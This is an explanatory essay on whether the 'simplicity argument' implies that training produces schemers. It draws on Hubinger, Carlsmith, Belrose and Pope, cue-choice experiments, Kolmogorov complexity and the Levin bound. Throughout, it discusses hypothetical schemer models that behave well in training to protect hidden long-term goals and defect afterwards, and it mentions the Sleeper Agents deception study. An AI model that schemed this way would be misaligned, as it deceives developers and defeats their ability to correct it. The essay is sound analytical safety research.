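# Which notion of complexity the simplicity argument for schemers requires

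## Schemers, shortcuts and the preference of training for simple solutions

In AI safety, a schemer is a model that behaves well in training because good behaviour there serves a longer-term goal of its own. According to the simplicity argument for schemers, training is more likely to produce them because it favours simple solutions, and a schemer can have a simpler goal than a model with the goal its developers intended. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a version of this argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which he introduced with the example of image classifiers that could learn to sort objects by either colour or shape, and that learn to use colour.

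The two cases look alike because in both, several solutions do equally well in training, and something other than performance determines which one the model learns. Whether we can learn anything about schemers from measurements on classifiers depends on what "simple" means in each case, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

### How training picks a solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. These are set by training rather than by hand, a process Ajeya Cotra describes in a 2021 guest post for the blog Cold Takes. The parameters start at random values. The developers feed the network an example, give its output a numerical score, and let an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. (The gradient is the slope of the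 error with respect to each parameter.) After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does the task well, though nobody has specified how it should do it.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) considers data points that lie on a straight line, fitted with a polynomial that has many more terms than it needs. Many settings of the coefficients produce curves that pass exactly through every point. One of these is the straight line, while others swing wildly between the points. All of them have zero error, so the data alone give no reason to choose one over another. But if the training procedure also adds a penalty for each coefficient, with larger penalties for higher powers, it selects the straight line, because that fits the data with the smallest total penalty.

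Neural networks are like the oversized polynomial. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that the same architecture and training method that learn to label photographs correctly can also fit randomly assigned labels, so the network's capacity cannot explain why it learns anything sensible. In their own experiment, they trained a small image-recognition network on a standard set of photographs, changing only the scale of the random starting values. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, every version got at least 99.5% of the training images right, but accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, so the networks had not all learned the same thing despite their similar training accuracy.

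A test on fresh data of the same kind does not always separate the candidates either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this problem in areas from medical imaging to language processing, where a training procedure can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently once deployed.

A training process's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The word "bias" is neutral here. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm must have restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Some of these assumptions are hard constraints. For example, a convolutional network's architecture forces it to treat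 a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Others are what Wilson calls soft biases, which favor some solutions without ruling any out, like the penalty on the polynomial.

A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias towards simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as a preference that exists even before training. If we set the parameters at random, some functions come up far more often than others, and these tend to be simple. This preference may not survive training. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, the influence of the starting scale nearly vanished when they switched to Adam, another common optimiser, and vanished altogether under a well-tuned version of ordinary gradient descent. They tested whether the influence of one feature of the starting point persisted, and did not measure simplicity. Still, their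 result is a reason not to speak of "the" inductive bias of neural networks, since the bias depends on the whole training procedure and can change with it.

### Schemers and aligned models

Cotra introduced the term "schemer" with an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants sincerely want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some have their own plans for the money and will behave impeccably until they have the job. The child can judge the applicants only by their behavior, and the first and third kinds behave alike while the child is watching.

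*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a stricter definition. Its schemers understand the process that trains them and set out to score well in it in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. An *aligned* model here means one that scores well because it has the goal its developers meant to instil. Carlsmith's nearest category is the "training saint", which pursues whatever the training process rewards and so can still be dangerous if the developers reward the wrong thing. He also discusses other models that would score well, including one that values the reward for its own sake. A full forecast would have to include these, but the simplicity argument is most interesting as a comparison between schemers and aligned models.

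To show why the two would behave the same way in training, Carlsmith reprints a toy example from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. Developers are training a robot to go to location A, but the robot's own long-term goal is to be at location B. If it heads for B now, the training process will adjust its parameters until it stops doing so, and the goal will be lost. So it goes to A in both training episodes, and to B in every episode after the adjustments end. A robot with the goal of reaching A would have made the same moves in training and earned the same scores, so the scores don't favour either robot.

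For this, the robot needs a hidden goal that reaches beyond the current episode, and it has to know that it is in training; otherwise it has no reason to hold back. Before a model knows this much about its situation, a wayward goal will often reduce its reward, and training will push against the goal. Carlsmith adds that a schemer must also reason about when to play along and when to stop, which may hurt its performance. It is therefore an idealisation to treat schemers and aligned models as performing equally well in training. Hubinger reaches this equality by assuming training environments so hard and so varied that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well in them. Schemers and aligned models both understand this. On this assumption, behaviour in training cannot separate them, and which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

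### Colour or shape

Hubinger then brings in the classifiers in his talk, crediting Cotra. Suppose we train a network to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then show it the same shapes with the colours swapped. The network could have learned to go by colour or by shape, since either rule gives a perfect score on the training images. According to Hubinger, it always learns colour. He says we have to do "this same sort of analysis" to find out how likely schemers are.

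Cotra's original version is more cautious. In it, a network is trained on red objects, all of one shape, labelled with the invented name "thneeb". It is then shown a red object of a different shape and an object of the right shape in another colour. Most people would pick the second as the thneeb, but she reports that neural networks *usually* pick the red one. She says that "we don't really know why", only that gradient descent finds a colour-recognising model more easily. Once training has found a model that recognises red perfectly, she adds, there is little pressure to find another.

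Hubinger attributes the choice to which rule is "simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement", as though these were one property, but they might not be. A rule could have a long description and still lie close to where training starts, so that gradient descent reaches it early and stops there. Later in the talk, Hubinger distinguishes a scenario in which the outcome depends on the path training takes from one in which all paths lead to much the same simple solution. He emphasizes simplicity only in the second. The colour example is consistent with both scenarios, because it shows that training favours one of two rules that fit equally well but doesn't show which property of the rule is responsible.

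The example also doesn't tell us which of our two models corresponds to colour. According to Cotra, pessimists about alignment think that the schemer is easy to find, like the red-recogniser, and that aligned models are "unnatural", like the shape-recogniser. Optimists think that the model which does what we intended is the easy one to find. To get further, we need a measure that we can compute for colour and shape, that predicts which of them a network will choose, and that we can then compute for goals.

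### How a cue-choice experiment works

This is why experiments on shortcuts seem to bear on scheming. A *cue* is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, that predicts the correct label. A *shortcut* is a cue that works in the training data but has little to do with the real task. For example, a network that learns to spot ducks by the water behind them is using a shortcut. To find out which cues networks prefer, researchers need to compare them on equal terms. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) sets up a comparison that illustrates the general method well.

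Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, but the training set contains only three: the first colour with the first shape, the second with the second, and the third with the third. Each of these pairs has its own label, so either colour or shape alone is enough for a perfect score. The experimenters give both cues the same number of categories so that neither starts with an advantage. Other properties vary at random.

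The test uses the whole grid, including the six combinations where the cues disagree. The experimenters grade the same answers twice, first with colour as the correct basis for the label and then with shape. A network that goes purely by colour gets all nine cells right under the first grading, but only the three on the diagonal under the second. In general, with L categories per cue, a network that relies wholly on one cue scores 100% for that cue and 1/L for every other. Networks that mix cues score in between.

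The method extends to more than two cues. If size is a third, a small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour. The class the network assigns to this image therefore indicates which cue it uses. Repeating the training and the test with different random starting values and architectures shows whether the preference is stable. The result is a *cue ranking*, the order in which a network relies on cues that predict the training labels equally well. Scimeca and colleagues found that colour ranked first for images of simple geometric figures.

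A ranking of this kind records which cues the networks relied on, but not how complex those cues are. Supporting the claim that the networks relied on colour *because* it is simple requires measuring each cue's simplicity in some other way and comparing the two orders.

### Bits and simplicity priors

The usual unit for such measurements is the bit. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each answer doubles the number of items we can tell apart, so ten answers can single out one item among 1,024. The length of a description in bits thus measures how much we have to specify to pick something out from the alternatives. Hubinger thinks of simplicity this way, as the number of bits it takes to find a given model in the space of possible models.

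A *simplicity prior* is a probability distribution over possible solutions, fixed before any data come in, that gives more weight to solutions with shorter descriptions. In the standard form, a solution h whose shortest description is K(h) bits long has a probability proportional to 2^−K(h). The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, which Sterkenburg examines. The formula makes sense if you imagine a computer that runs programs written by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, and each extra bit halves that probability because one more toss has to land the right way.

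For two solutions A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is

P(A) / P(B) = 2^(K(B) − K(A)).

Under a strict simplicity prior, A is twice as likely as B if it is one bit shorter, about a thousand times as likely if it is ten bits shorter, and about a quadrillion times as likely if it is fifty bits shorter. Even a modest saving in description length would therefore be decisive. But we cannot tell from the formula whether gradient descent behaves like a strict simplicity prior, or for which measure of length.

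Data can outweigh the prior. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice of features as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to describe the data given the rule. Suppose a complex rule takes 40 bits more than a crude one but saves a tenth of a bit on every example, because it predicts the labels better. The complex rule then gives the shorter total description once there are more than 400 examples. In the colour-or-shape case, however, both rules predict the training labels perfectly, so the data take the same number of bits under either rule, however many examples we add, and only the length of the rule can decide between them. The same holds for the schemer and the aligned model, if they really perform equally well.

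We can also run the conversion backwards and assign a short description to anything that is already probable, but this only restates the probabilities we started with. Carlsmith calls the result *trivial simplicity*. He gives the example of a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes one bit to describe, which makes it "simpler" than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Sterkenburg makes the matching formal point that simplicity is always relative to a chosen way of measuring description length, just as high probability is relative to a chosen distribution. If we call colour simple because networks choose it, we haven't explained why they choose it, and we can't go on to predict what they will do with goals. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely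 to be true, has content only when we can say what is simple without already knowing what is likely.

Independent measures of complexity exist, but there are too many of them. Das and colleagues list several from the literature that are not equivalent, such as how rapidly a function oscillates, how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input, and how many flat pieces it divides the input space into. Scimeca and colleagues explain their ranking of cues by the length of each cue's shortest description. Hubinger speaks of the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, while Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters the algorithm takes up.

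The two cases also compare different things. A classifier has to build its rule from pixels whether it learns colour or shape, and that rule is the whole solution. As Hubinger describes them, a schemer and an aligned model have the same understanding of the world and the same ability to plan, but apply them to different goals. It is therefore unclear whether "simpler" means the same thing when it explains why a network learns colour over shape as it does in the claim that a schemer's goal is simpler than an aligned one.

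## The simplicity argument step by step and what it needs from a complexity measure

Hubinger makes his simplicity argument for the scenario in which the path of training hardly matters. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he divides a trained model into three parts. The world model represents how the world works, and the optimisation procedure searches for ways to achieve things in it. The third part is the *mesa-objective*, the goal the trained model itself pursues, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. He doesn't expect real models to divide this neatly, but he thinks the conclusions will carry over to messier ones.

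The argument then goes as follows.

1. A model's complexity is the complexity of its world model, plus that of its optimisation procedure, plus that of its goal.
2. All models that do perfectly in a sufficiently demanding training process have essentially the same world model and the same optimisation procedure.
3. The simplest goal that makes a model aligned grows more complex as the training objective does. The simplest goal that makes a model a schemer does not.
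4. Training favours models with lower total complexity.
5. So if the training objective is complex enough, training favours schemers.

If we write K for complexity, premises 1 and 2 let us cancel everything except the goals:

K(aligned model) − K(schemer) = K(aligned goal) − K(schemer's goal).

Hubinger supports premise 2 with the example of an agent that learned to play the game CoinRun. The agent was supposed to fetch a gold coin, but the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. The developers can fix this by moving the coin. Hubinger expects developers to arrive at the demanding training he assumes by closing one loophole after another in this way. The models that still score perfectly all need the same knowledge of the world and the ability to plan for many different tasks.

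### Three kinds of model that score perfectly

For premise 3, Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of aligned model from the schemer, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he is devoted to the Bible and will do whatever he finds there. Blaise Pascal, of Pascal's wager, doesn't particularly care about the Bible but follows it to stay out of hell.

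An *internally aligned* model has the developers' objective as its own goal. That goal has to contain the whole training objective, so every added detail of what the developers want makes the goal longer.

A *corrigibly aligned* model is like Luther. Its goal is to find out what the developers want and do it, so it only needs a way to identify the right source of instructions. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This rule is short, but it fails if the first thing the duckling sees is a human. Rules like "do what this person says" can fail in similar ways, so the goal needs enough detail to pick out the right source in every training situation. Hubinger thinks this takes a shorter description than spelling out the whole objective, but the description still gets longer as the objective gets more complex.

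A *deceptively aligned* model is like Pascal, and is what we have been calling a schemer. It can have any long-term goal, such as accumulating paperclips, stamps or gold coins. The complexity of specifying that goal stays the same however complicated the training objective becomes.

Premise 3 therefore gives schemers an advantage only when the training objective is complex. Carlsmith points out in *Simplicity arguments* that Hubinger and his co-authors elsewhere describe predicting the next piece of text as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. On that task, a schemer would have almost no simplicity advantage. Making a goal long-term may also add substantial complexity. One reader of Hubinger's talk objects that a model's early goals may depend on timing, such as finishing its work near the end of a task, and that it isn't obvious how training would easily extend these goals to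 the distant future.

### Code length, bits and the number of models

We have not yet said what K measures. When Hubinger introduces simplicity in the talk, he asks "what is the length of the code necessary to write that algorithm down?" He then asks how many bits it takes to find the model we want in the space of all models. "As a first pass", he replaces this with a count of the models in each class. He says there is essentially one Christ, a few Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals. Finally, he returns to comparing the simplest goal in each class, arguing that under a simplicity prior the simplest member approximates the class well.

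Code length is a property of a single algorithm, so it differs from a count of the algorithms in a class. The number of bits needed to find a class is another way to express that count. If schemers take up 1/1,024 of the space, narrowing the space down to them takes ten bits, regardless of the length of any one schemer's code.

What we count also matters. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and almost every function that gets the 992 training sums right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but real networks generalise.

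A commenter on the essay shows that counting programs instead of functions gives the opposite prediction. Suppose a network is like a one-megabyte computer file. A table of the training data takes up half the file, and the other half can hold anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. A simple algorithm takes up one kilobyte and leaves 999 kilobytes free, so there are 2^7,992,000 such files. Here shorter code means more models, because every bit the algorithm saves doubles the number of ways to fill the rest of the file.

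The two comparisons can also disagree, as Hubinger shows with an example in the same comments. Let the simplest aligned goal take *a* bits. Let a schemer's goal take *l* bits to make it long-term and another *b* bits to settle which long-term goal it is. Any choice of the *b* bits gives a schemer, so only the *l* bits have to be right. Suppose that *a* is 20, *l* is 15 and *b* is 10. Each schemer's goal then takes 25 bits, so if we compare the simplest member of each class, the aligned goal is 32 times as likely under a simplicity prior. But there are 1,024 schemers' goals, so if we compare the whole classes, a schemer is 32 times as likely as the aligned model. Hubinger thinks schemers probably win both comparisons in reality, but his example shows that an argument about the simplest goal differs from one about the number of goals.

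Neither calculation uses the parameters of an actual network. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute exactly the same function, so another commenter objects that there isn't just one Christ among them. Hubinger replies that he had programs in mind. He says he would be happy to count parameter settings, but that researchers don't understand that space well enough to do it effectively.

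### Four conditions on the measure

The argument can fail at four points if we choose the wrong measure of complexity, so a suitable measure has to meet a condition at each one.

1. It has to measure the right object, which is the goal given the world model. Otherwise the parts that all models share don't cancel as premises 1 and 2 require.
2. Training has to favour low values of it. Otherwise premise 4 is false.
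3. We have to be able to define it independently of what training picks. Otherwise premise 4 is true by definition, and we can't establish premise 3 without already knowing the conclusion.
4. The differences have to be large enough to matter. Otherwise something else about training could outweigh them, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

The first condition comes from how description lengths add up. If W is the world model, O the optimisation procedure and G the goal, the length of the whole is, up to small terms,

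K(W, O, G) = K(W) + K(O | W) + K(G | W, O),

where the vertical bar means "given". The last term is a *conditional complexity*. It counts only what we have to add to specify the goal once we already have the other two parts. Written out from scratch, "act in accordance with human values" might be enormously long. But a schemer has to know what its developers want in order to play along, so its world model contains that description too. A reader of Hubinger's talk concludes that an aligned model's goal could simply refer to the description in its world model, and might then be no longer than a schemer's. What such a reference costs is a question about pointers to concepts. A measure that prices each goal from scratch leaves that question out, and credits the schemer with a saving it may not make.

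### Whether scheming needs extra machinery

Premise 2 could also fail if the schemer needs something that the aligned model can do without. Carlsmith is not convinced that the two models differ only in their goals. A schemer has to work out that a high score will help it later and judge when to stop cooperating. He suggests that this reasoning might take up parameters of its own, especially if a model's pursuit of goals is "messy" and doesn't come from a separate part that can serve any goal.

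Someone in Hubinger's audience raised the same worry, asking whether a schemer must be strictly more complex. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not more weights, the parameters fixed by training. For example, a schemer whose goal is gold coins uses its world model each time it acts to work out what the training process rewards, and then does that. The result of this reasoning exists only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes as it handles an input. On this view, the reasoning makes a schemer slower but doesn't make its description longer.

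Hubinger counts schemers' slowness against them. He thinks a bias towards fast models would favour aligned ones, but he doubts developers could use a strong one, because he expects models chosen for speed to generalise badly.

His answer relies on a general-purpose planner. If a model can already find the means to any end in its world model, giving it a long-term goal is enough to make it reason about training. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such planners. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that keeping a planner separate from its goal is inefficient, because the model has to retain information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needs it. A network that specialises can drop this information. It would then have no ready-made planner that could take on a new goal, and a schemer might need the added complexity of its own planner.

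They also argue that scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning, which they expect to be hard to implement because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. This objection is strongest for a single pass through the network, because every layer has its own parameters and an extra step of reasoning may well require more weights as well as more time. But as one commenter notes, systems built on language models can already carry out long chains of reasoning. They write out intermediate steps and read them back in, using the same parameters for every step. Hubinger's distinction between computation and weights is much more plausible for these systems.

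There is a little experimental evidence. Hubinger points to *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and then put them through safety training. He reports that the deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones, which suggests that training doesn't remove it from large models as unnecessary overhead. A commenter objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, and Hubinger accepted that he had been too strong in saying that the results "disprove" the idea that training removes deceptive reasoning. The study tested whether training removes this reasoning and didn't measure how much complexity is needed to build it.

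If the machinery adds *m* bits, the schemer's advantage shrinks to K(aligned goal) − K(schemer's goal) − *m*. Carlsmith says in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that the extra thinking a schemer has to do seems more important to him than its simpler goal.

### Why training would favour simple goals

Premise 4 needs evidence about training. Hubinger offers some in his talk, including *grokking*, in which a network learning arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on exactly the right algorithm. He takes this as a sign that training ends at the same simple solution whatever happens along the way. An audience member pointed out that the effect disappears without weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large parameter values. So even here, whether training favours the simple solution may depend on a choice the developers make, and the solution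 in this case is an algorithm for arithmetic.

Carlsmith finds one explanation most compelling: an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them for other tasks that earn reward. This could apply to goals, since a compact goal would leave a model more capacity for everything else. He is more doubtful about an explanation based on Occam's razor. Training may favour simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a network biased towards simple patterns predicts better. But unless there are moral facts to discover, there is no true goal for a model to find. A preference for simple goals would therefore have to carry over from predicting the world, even though simplicity doesn't make a goal more accurate.

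A strong preference for simple goals would also have odd consequences. Carlsmith supposes that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed picture of the world. If training selects hard for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter, we should expect schemers that want to maximize hydrogen, even if their training focused entirely on gold coins. He is sceptical of this prediction. One could reply that goals prominent in training are simpler for the model, but then the developers' own objective should be simpler too.

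The same pressure could remove the reason to scheme. A schemer plays along so that training won't change its goal, but playing along doesn't protect the goal if training keeps simplifying it anyway. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger answers that the model can reason that it may be the one that training's biases favour, in which case it ought to score well. Carlsmith replies that a model has no reason to think this if it can tell that its goal could be simpler.

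### Simple or merely probable

Under Carlsmith's trivial simplicity, a hypothesis counts as simple because it is probable, so premise 4 would be true automatically. But the claim in premise 3 that a schemer's goal is simpler would then only mean that training is more likely to produce it, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

Carlsmith suspects that people sometimes argue this way without noticing. He compares it to saying that gas spread evenly through a box is in a "simpler" state than gas gathered in one corner, because it takes less work to bring about. In the same sense, schemers' goals might be "simple" because there are so many of them that training doesn't have to search far to find one. This is a claim about the whole set, and any particular schemer's goal could still be very complex. Hubinger's bits in model space are open to the same confusion. They can be informative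 if we decide in advance how much weight to give each part of the space, for instance by how often randomly chosen parameters land there. But we then need evidence that training follows that weighting.

Belrose and Pope argue that "simplicity" is highly ambiguous and that it isn't clear which notion, if any, is relevant. A natural way to make it precise is description length, but that depends on the language of the description. In an efficient language, which gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, a short description does imply a high probability. But then "simple" just means "likely", so we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to find out which are likely. The alternative is to study the inductive biases that networks actually have, which Belrose and Pope believe count against scheming.

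They add a parody of the simplicity argument. A network that memorises its training data can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, whereas a network that generalises has to behave in complex ways on them. By this reasoning, memorising is simpler and training should favour it, but we know that it doesn't.

The parody works only if "simple" is left vague. Carlsmith replies in the comments that it seems far from simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function. We can check this with program length, since a program that switches needs code for the training data, code for everything else, and a test to tell them apart. A schemer also behaves differently once training is over, but Carlsmith points out that it pursues the same goal throughout. If its planner works as Hubinger supposes, the change in behaviour follows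 from that goal and the new circumstances, so the schemer doesn't need a separate rule for switching.

Hubinger answers the charge of ambiguity with a definition. He starts from Solomonoff's computer, which runs programs generated by coin tosses. This favours short programs without anyone having to decide which outcomes are likely. The resulting prior still depends on the computer, so Hubinger says we should choose the computer whose prior best matches how machine learning generalises. Belrose replies that a steep preference for short programs is itself a substantive assumption, and sees no reason why conclusions about Turing machines (idealised computers) should apply to neural networks.

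Choosing the computer in this way looks circular, as Belrose and Pope complain, because it defines simplicity by what training produces. It need not be circular if we use one kind of case to choose the computer and make predictions about another. We could fit the measure to results on images and arithmetic, then apply it unchanged to goals. But many computers might match those results equally well and still make different goals simple, in which case the fit would not settle the question about schemers.

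Belrose also describes a measure that avoids the dilemma. Under fairly weak assumptions, a network with random parameters tends to compute low-frequency functions, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. We can work out a function's frequency without knowing whether training would pick it, so this notion of simplicity is precise and distinct from likelihood. Belrose thinks it counts against schemers, which have to change their behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that they are no longer being tested. But frequency describes a model's whole input-output behaviour, not its goal given its world model. Hubinger says he likes arguments from this kind of prior, but that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception.

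### How large the difference has to be

Hubinger says the size of the gap matters a lot. He describes developers as "some number of bits underwater", meaning the number of bits by which training favors a schemer over an aligned model. At ten bits, he thinks something as modest as combining several models might close the gap. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to rethink how they train models altogether. He guesses that training a model to show its reasoning, and checking that reasoning for deception, would gain them about two bits. He doesn't know how large the gap is, though he would be surprised if it were only one or two bits in either direction. Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the difference may be very small once we take the world model as given.

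A small difference in bits would still be decisive if training behaved like a strict simplicity prior. Hubinger's calculations assume that it does, but Carlsmith does not take this for granted. If the preference for simplicity is weaker, the same difference matters much less. Suppose that a model's probability falls as 2^(−K/100) instead of 2^(−K), so that every additional hundred bits halves the probability. A schemer that is fifty bits simpler than the aligned model is then only about 1.4 times as likely, and a modest bias towards faster models could cancel that advantage.

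## Complexity as program length

Hubinger asks how much code it would take to write down a model's algorithm. This is the algorithm's *program length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that does what the network does. Mathematicians have studied an ideal form of this quantity since the 1960s. They know how much it depends on the programming language, and this dependence matters a great deal when we compare two particular goals.

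### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

Take a universal programming language U, meaning one that can express any computation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length of the shortest program in U that prints x and then stops:

K_U(x) = min { length of p : p is a program in U that prints x }.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full. Most strings are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The definition also covers functions. K_U(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x.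 An image classifier is a function from images to labels, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity too.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could, and it took 10,000 bits. With a few more lines, we could make it go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The resulting program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. As Carlsmith notes, the practical obstacle is that some short program may still be running, and we can't always tell whether it will ever stop and print our string. Compressing a string gives an upper limit on K but doesn't show how far below that limit K is, so experimenters have to use a stand-in.

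K also depends on U. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This holds because putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest program for x in V gives a program for x in U. The same construction works in the other direction, so the constant is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, which is the same for every x.

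Sterkenburg points out that how much the choice of language matters depends on what we hold fixed. For any two fixed languages, the constant becomes negligible per symbol as strings get longer. But if we fix the string first and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like. We could even design a language in which a single symbol is the command to print that string. Simplicity priors built on different languages can likewise assign very different probabilities to the same sequence. The simplicity argument compares particular goals, so it can't rely on the constant becoming negligible.

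### Re-writing a network's algorithm

Carlsmith calls Hubinger's version of program length *re-writing simplicity*. We imagine taking the algorithm that a network's weights implement, re-writing it in a language like Python, and measuring the length of the code. This differs slightly from the Kolmogorov complexity of the network's function. Two networks that sort lists correctly compute the same function, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity even if one uses a neat method and the other a clumsy one. The clumsy method takes more code to re-write, so the two networks differ in re-writing simplicity.

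According to Carlsmith, people who use this notion usually assume that the network implements a more abstract algorithm that can be rewritten in Python. Otherwise, the Python program might just list the weights and give instructions for multiplying them, so its length would reflect the network's size.

He also doubts that we can ignore the choice of language on the grounds that it "only adds a constant", since it isn't clear when such constants matter. He suspects that many discussions rest on an unstated assumption he calls *simplicity realism*, the view that things have an objective simplicity which different measures all track imperfectly. He grants that this view may have some merit, because different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume it.

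A toy example shows what can go wrong without that assumption. Suppose a network has to separate red triangles from blue squares. It could use a colour rule ("is there more red than blue?") or a shape rule ("does the figure have three corners?"). We write both rules in two languages. Language A, from photo editing, has a built-in command for the average colour of an image, while language B, from technical drawing, has one for counting corners. Each language can express the other's command, but only by spelling it out. The numbers are invented.

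| | Colour rule | Shape rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 30 bits | 150 bits | Colour, by 120 bits |
| Language B | 110 bits | 30 bits | Shape, by 80 bits |

Under a strict simplicity prior, colour is about 10^36 times as likely as shape in language A, while shape is about 10^24 times as likely as colour in language B. Both results are consistent with the invariance theorem. If an interpreter for either language can be written in 200 bits of the other, the theorem allows each rule's length to change by up to 200 bits when we switch languages, and these rules change by 80 and 120 bits.

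Switching languages can lengthen one rule by up to c bits and shorten the other by up to c bits, so the gap between them can change by up to 2c. The theorem therefore guarantees that the rules keep their order only if the gap is larger than 2c, which is 400 bits here. For realistic languages the constant is much larger. An interpreter for Python, written for a bare Turing machine, would take far more than the 10,000 bits that Hubinger gives as an alarming advantage for schemers. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether schemers would keep an advantage of that size in another language.

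Insisting on a "natural" language doesn't help much, because A and B would each look natural to the people who use them. Choosing between them means deciding which concepts are basic, and a simplicity argument about goals would have to make a similar decision about "paperclips" and "what the developers want".

### What random networks compute

Evidence that networks favour short programs has to come from experiments that replace K with a stand-in. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) set the pattern for this research in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They asked how often each function comes up if we set a network's parameters at random, without training.

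Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write any function of them as a string of 128 outputs, listed in a fixed order. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used *Lempel-Ziv complexity* as their stand-in for K. It comes from the family of compression methods behind zip files. The algorithm reads the string and builds a dictionary of the patterns it finds. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary and gets a low score.

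Among a hundred million random networks, some functions came up repeatedly, and all of the common ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. If every function were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly all have computed different functions. Extrapolating beyond their sample, the researchers estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

They had expected this pattern from a result about maps from inputs to outputs in general. Applied to networks, it puts a ceiling on the probability P(f) that random parameters produce the function f:

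P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound. The result requires that the map from parameters to functions itself has a short description, and that many parameter settings give the same function. The theoretical version, with the true K and a equal to 1, is known as the *Levin bound*.

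### Is the bound empty?

Carlsmith worries that the Levin bound is nearly vacuous. He hasn't studied it in depth, but a summary he read derived it from the fact that any probability distribution gives us a code. We assign short codewords to likely items and long ones to unlikely items, so that an item with probability P gets about −log₂ P bits. To describe a function, we can then describe the distribution followed by the function's codeword:

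K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + (bits needed to describe the distribution) + a constant.

Rearranging this gives the Levin bound. We used no facts about neural networks to derive it, so likely functions seem to count as simple merely because they are likely, which is Carlsmith's trivial simplicity again.

The bound has some content, because the length of the distribution's description depends on the network. If a distribution strongly favours one long, patternless string, its description has to contain that string, which makes the bound too high to be useful. But the bound is much weaker than it looks, since it is also satisfied by a distribution that gives all 2^128 functions the same probability and so has no preference for simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will follow the formula. The bound also allows some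 simple functions to almost never come up, because it sets only a maximum probability for each function.

The experiments are more informative, as Carlsmith agrees. Valle Pérez and colleagues fixed the Lempel-Ziv measure before they looked at which functions came up, and random networks could have favoured strings that compress badly. They also found that probability falls with other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. These measures correlate, but they differ in which regularities they detect. The results therefore support a preference for simplicity in some sense, but they don't show that program length is the right measure of it.

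### Turning the preference up and down

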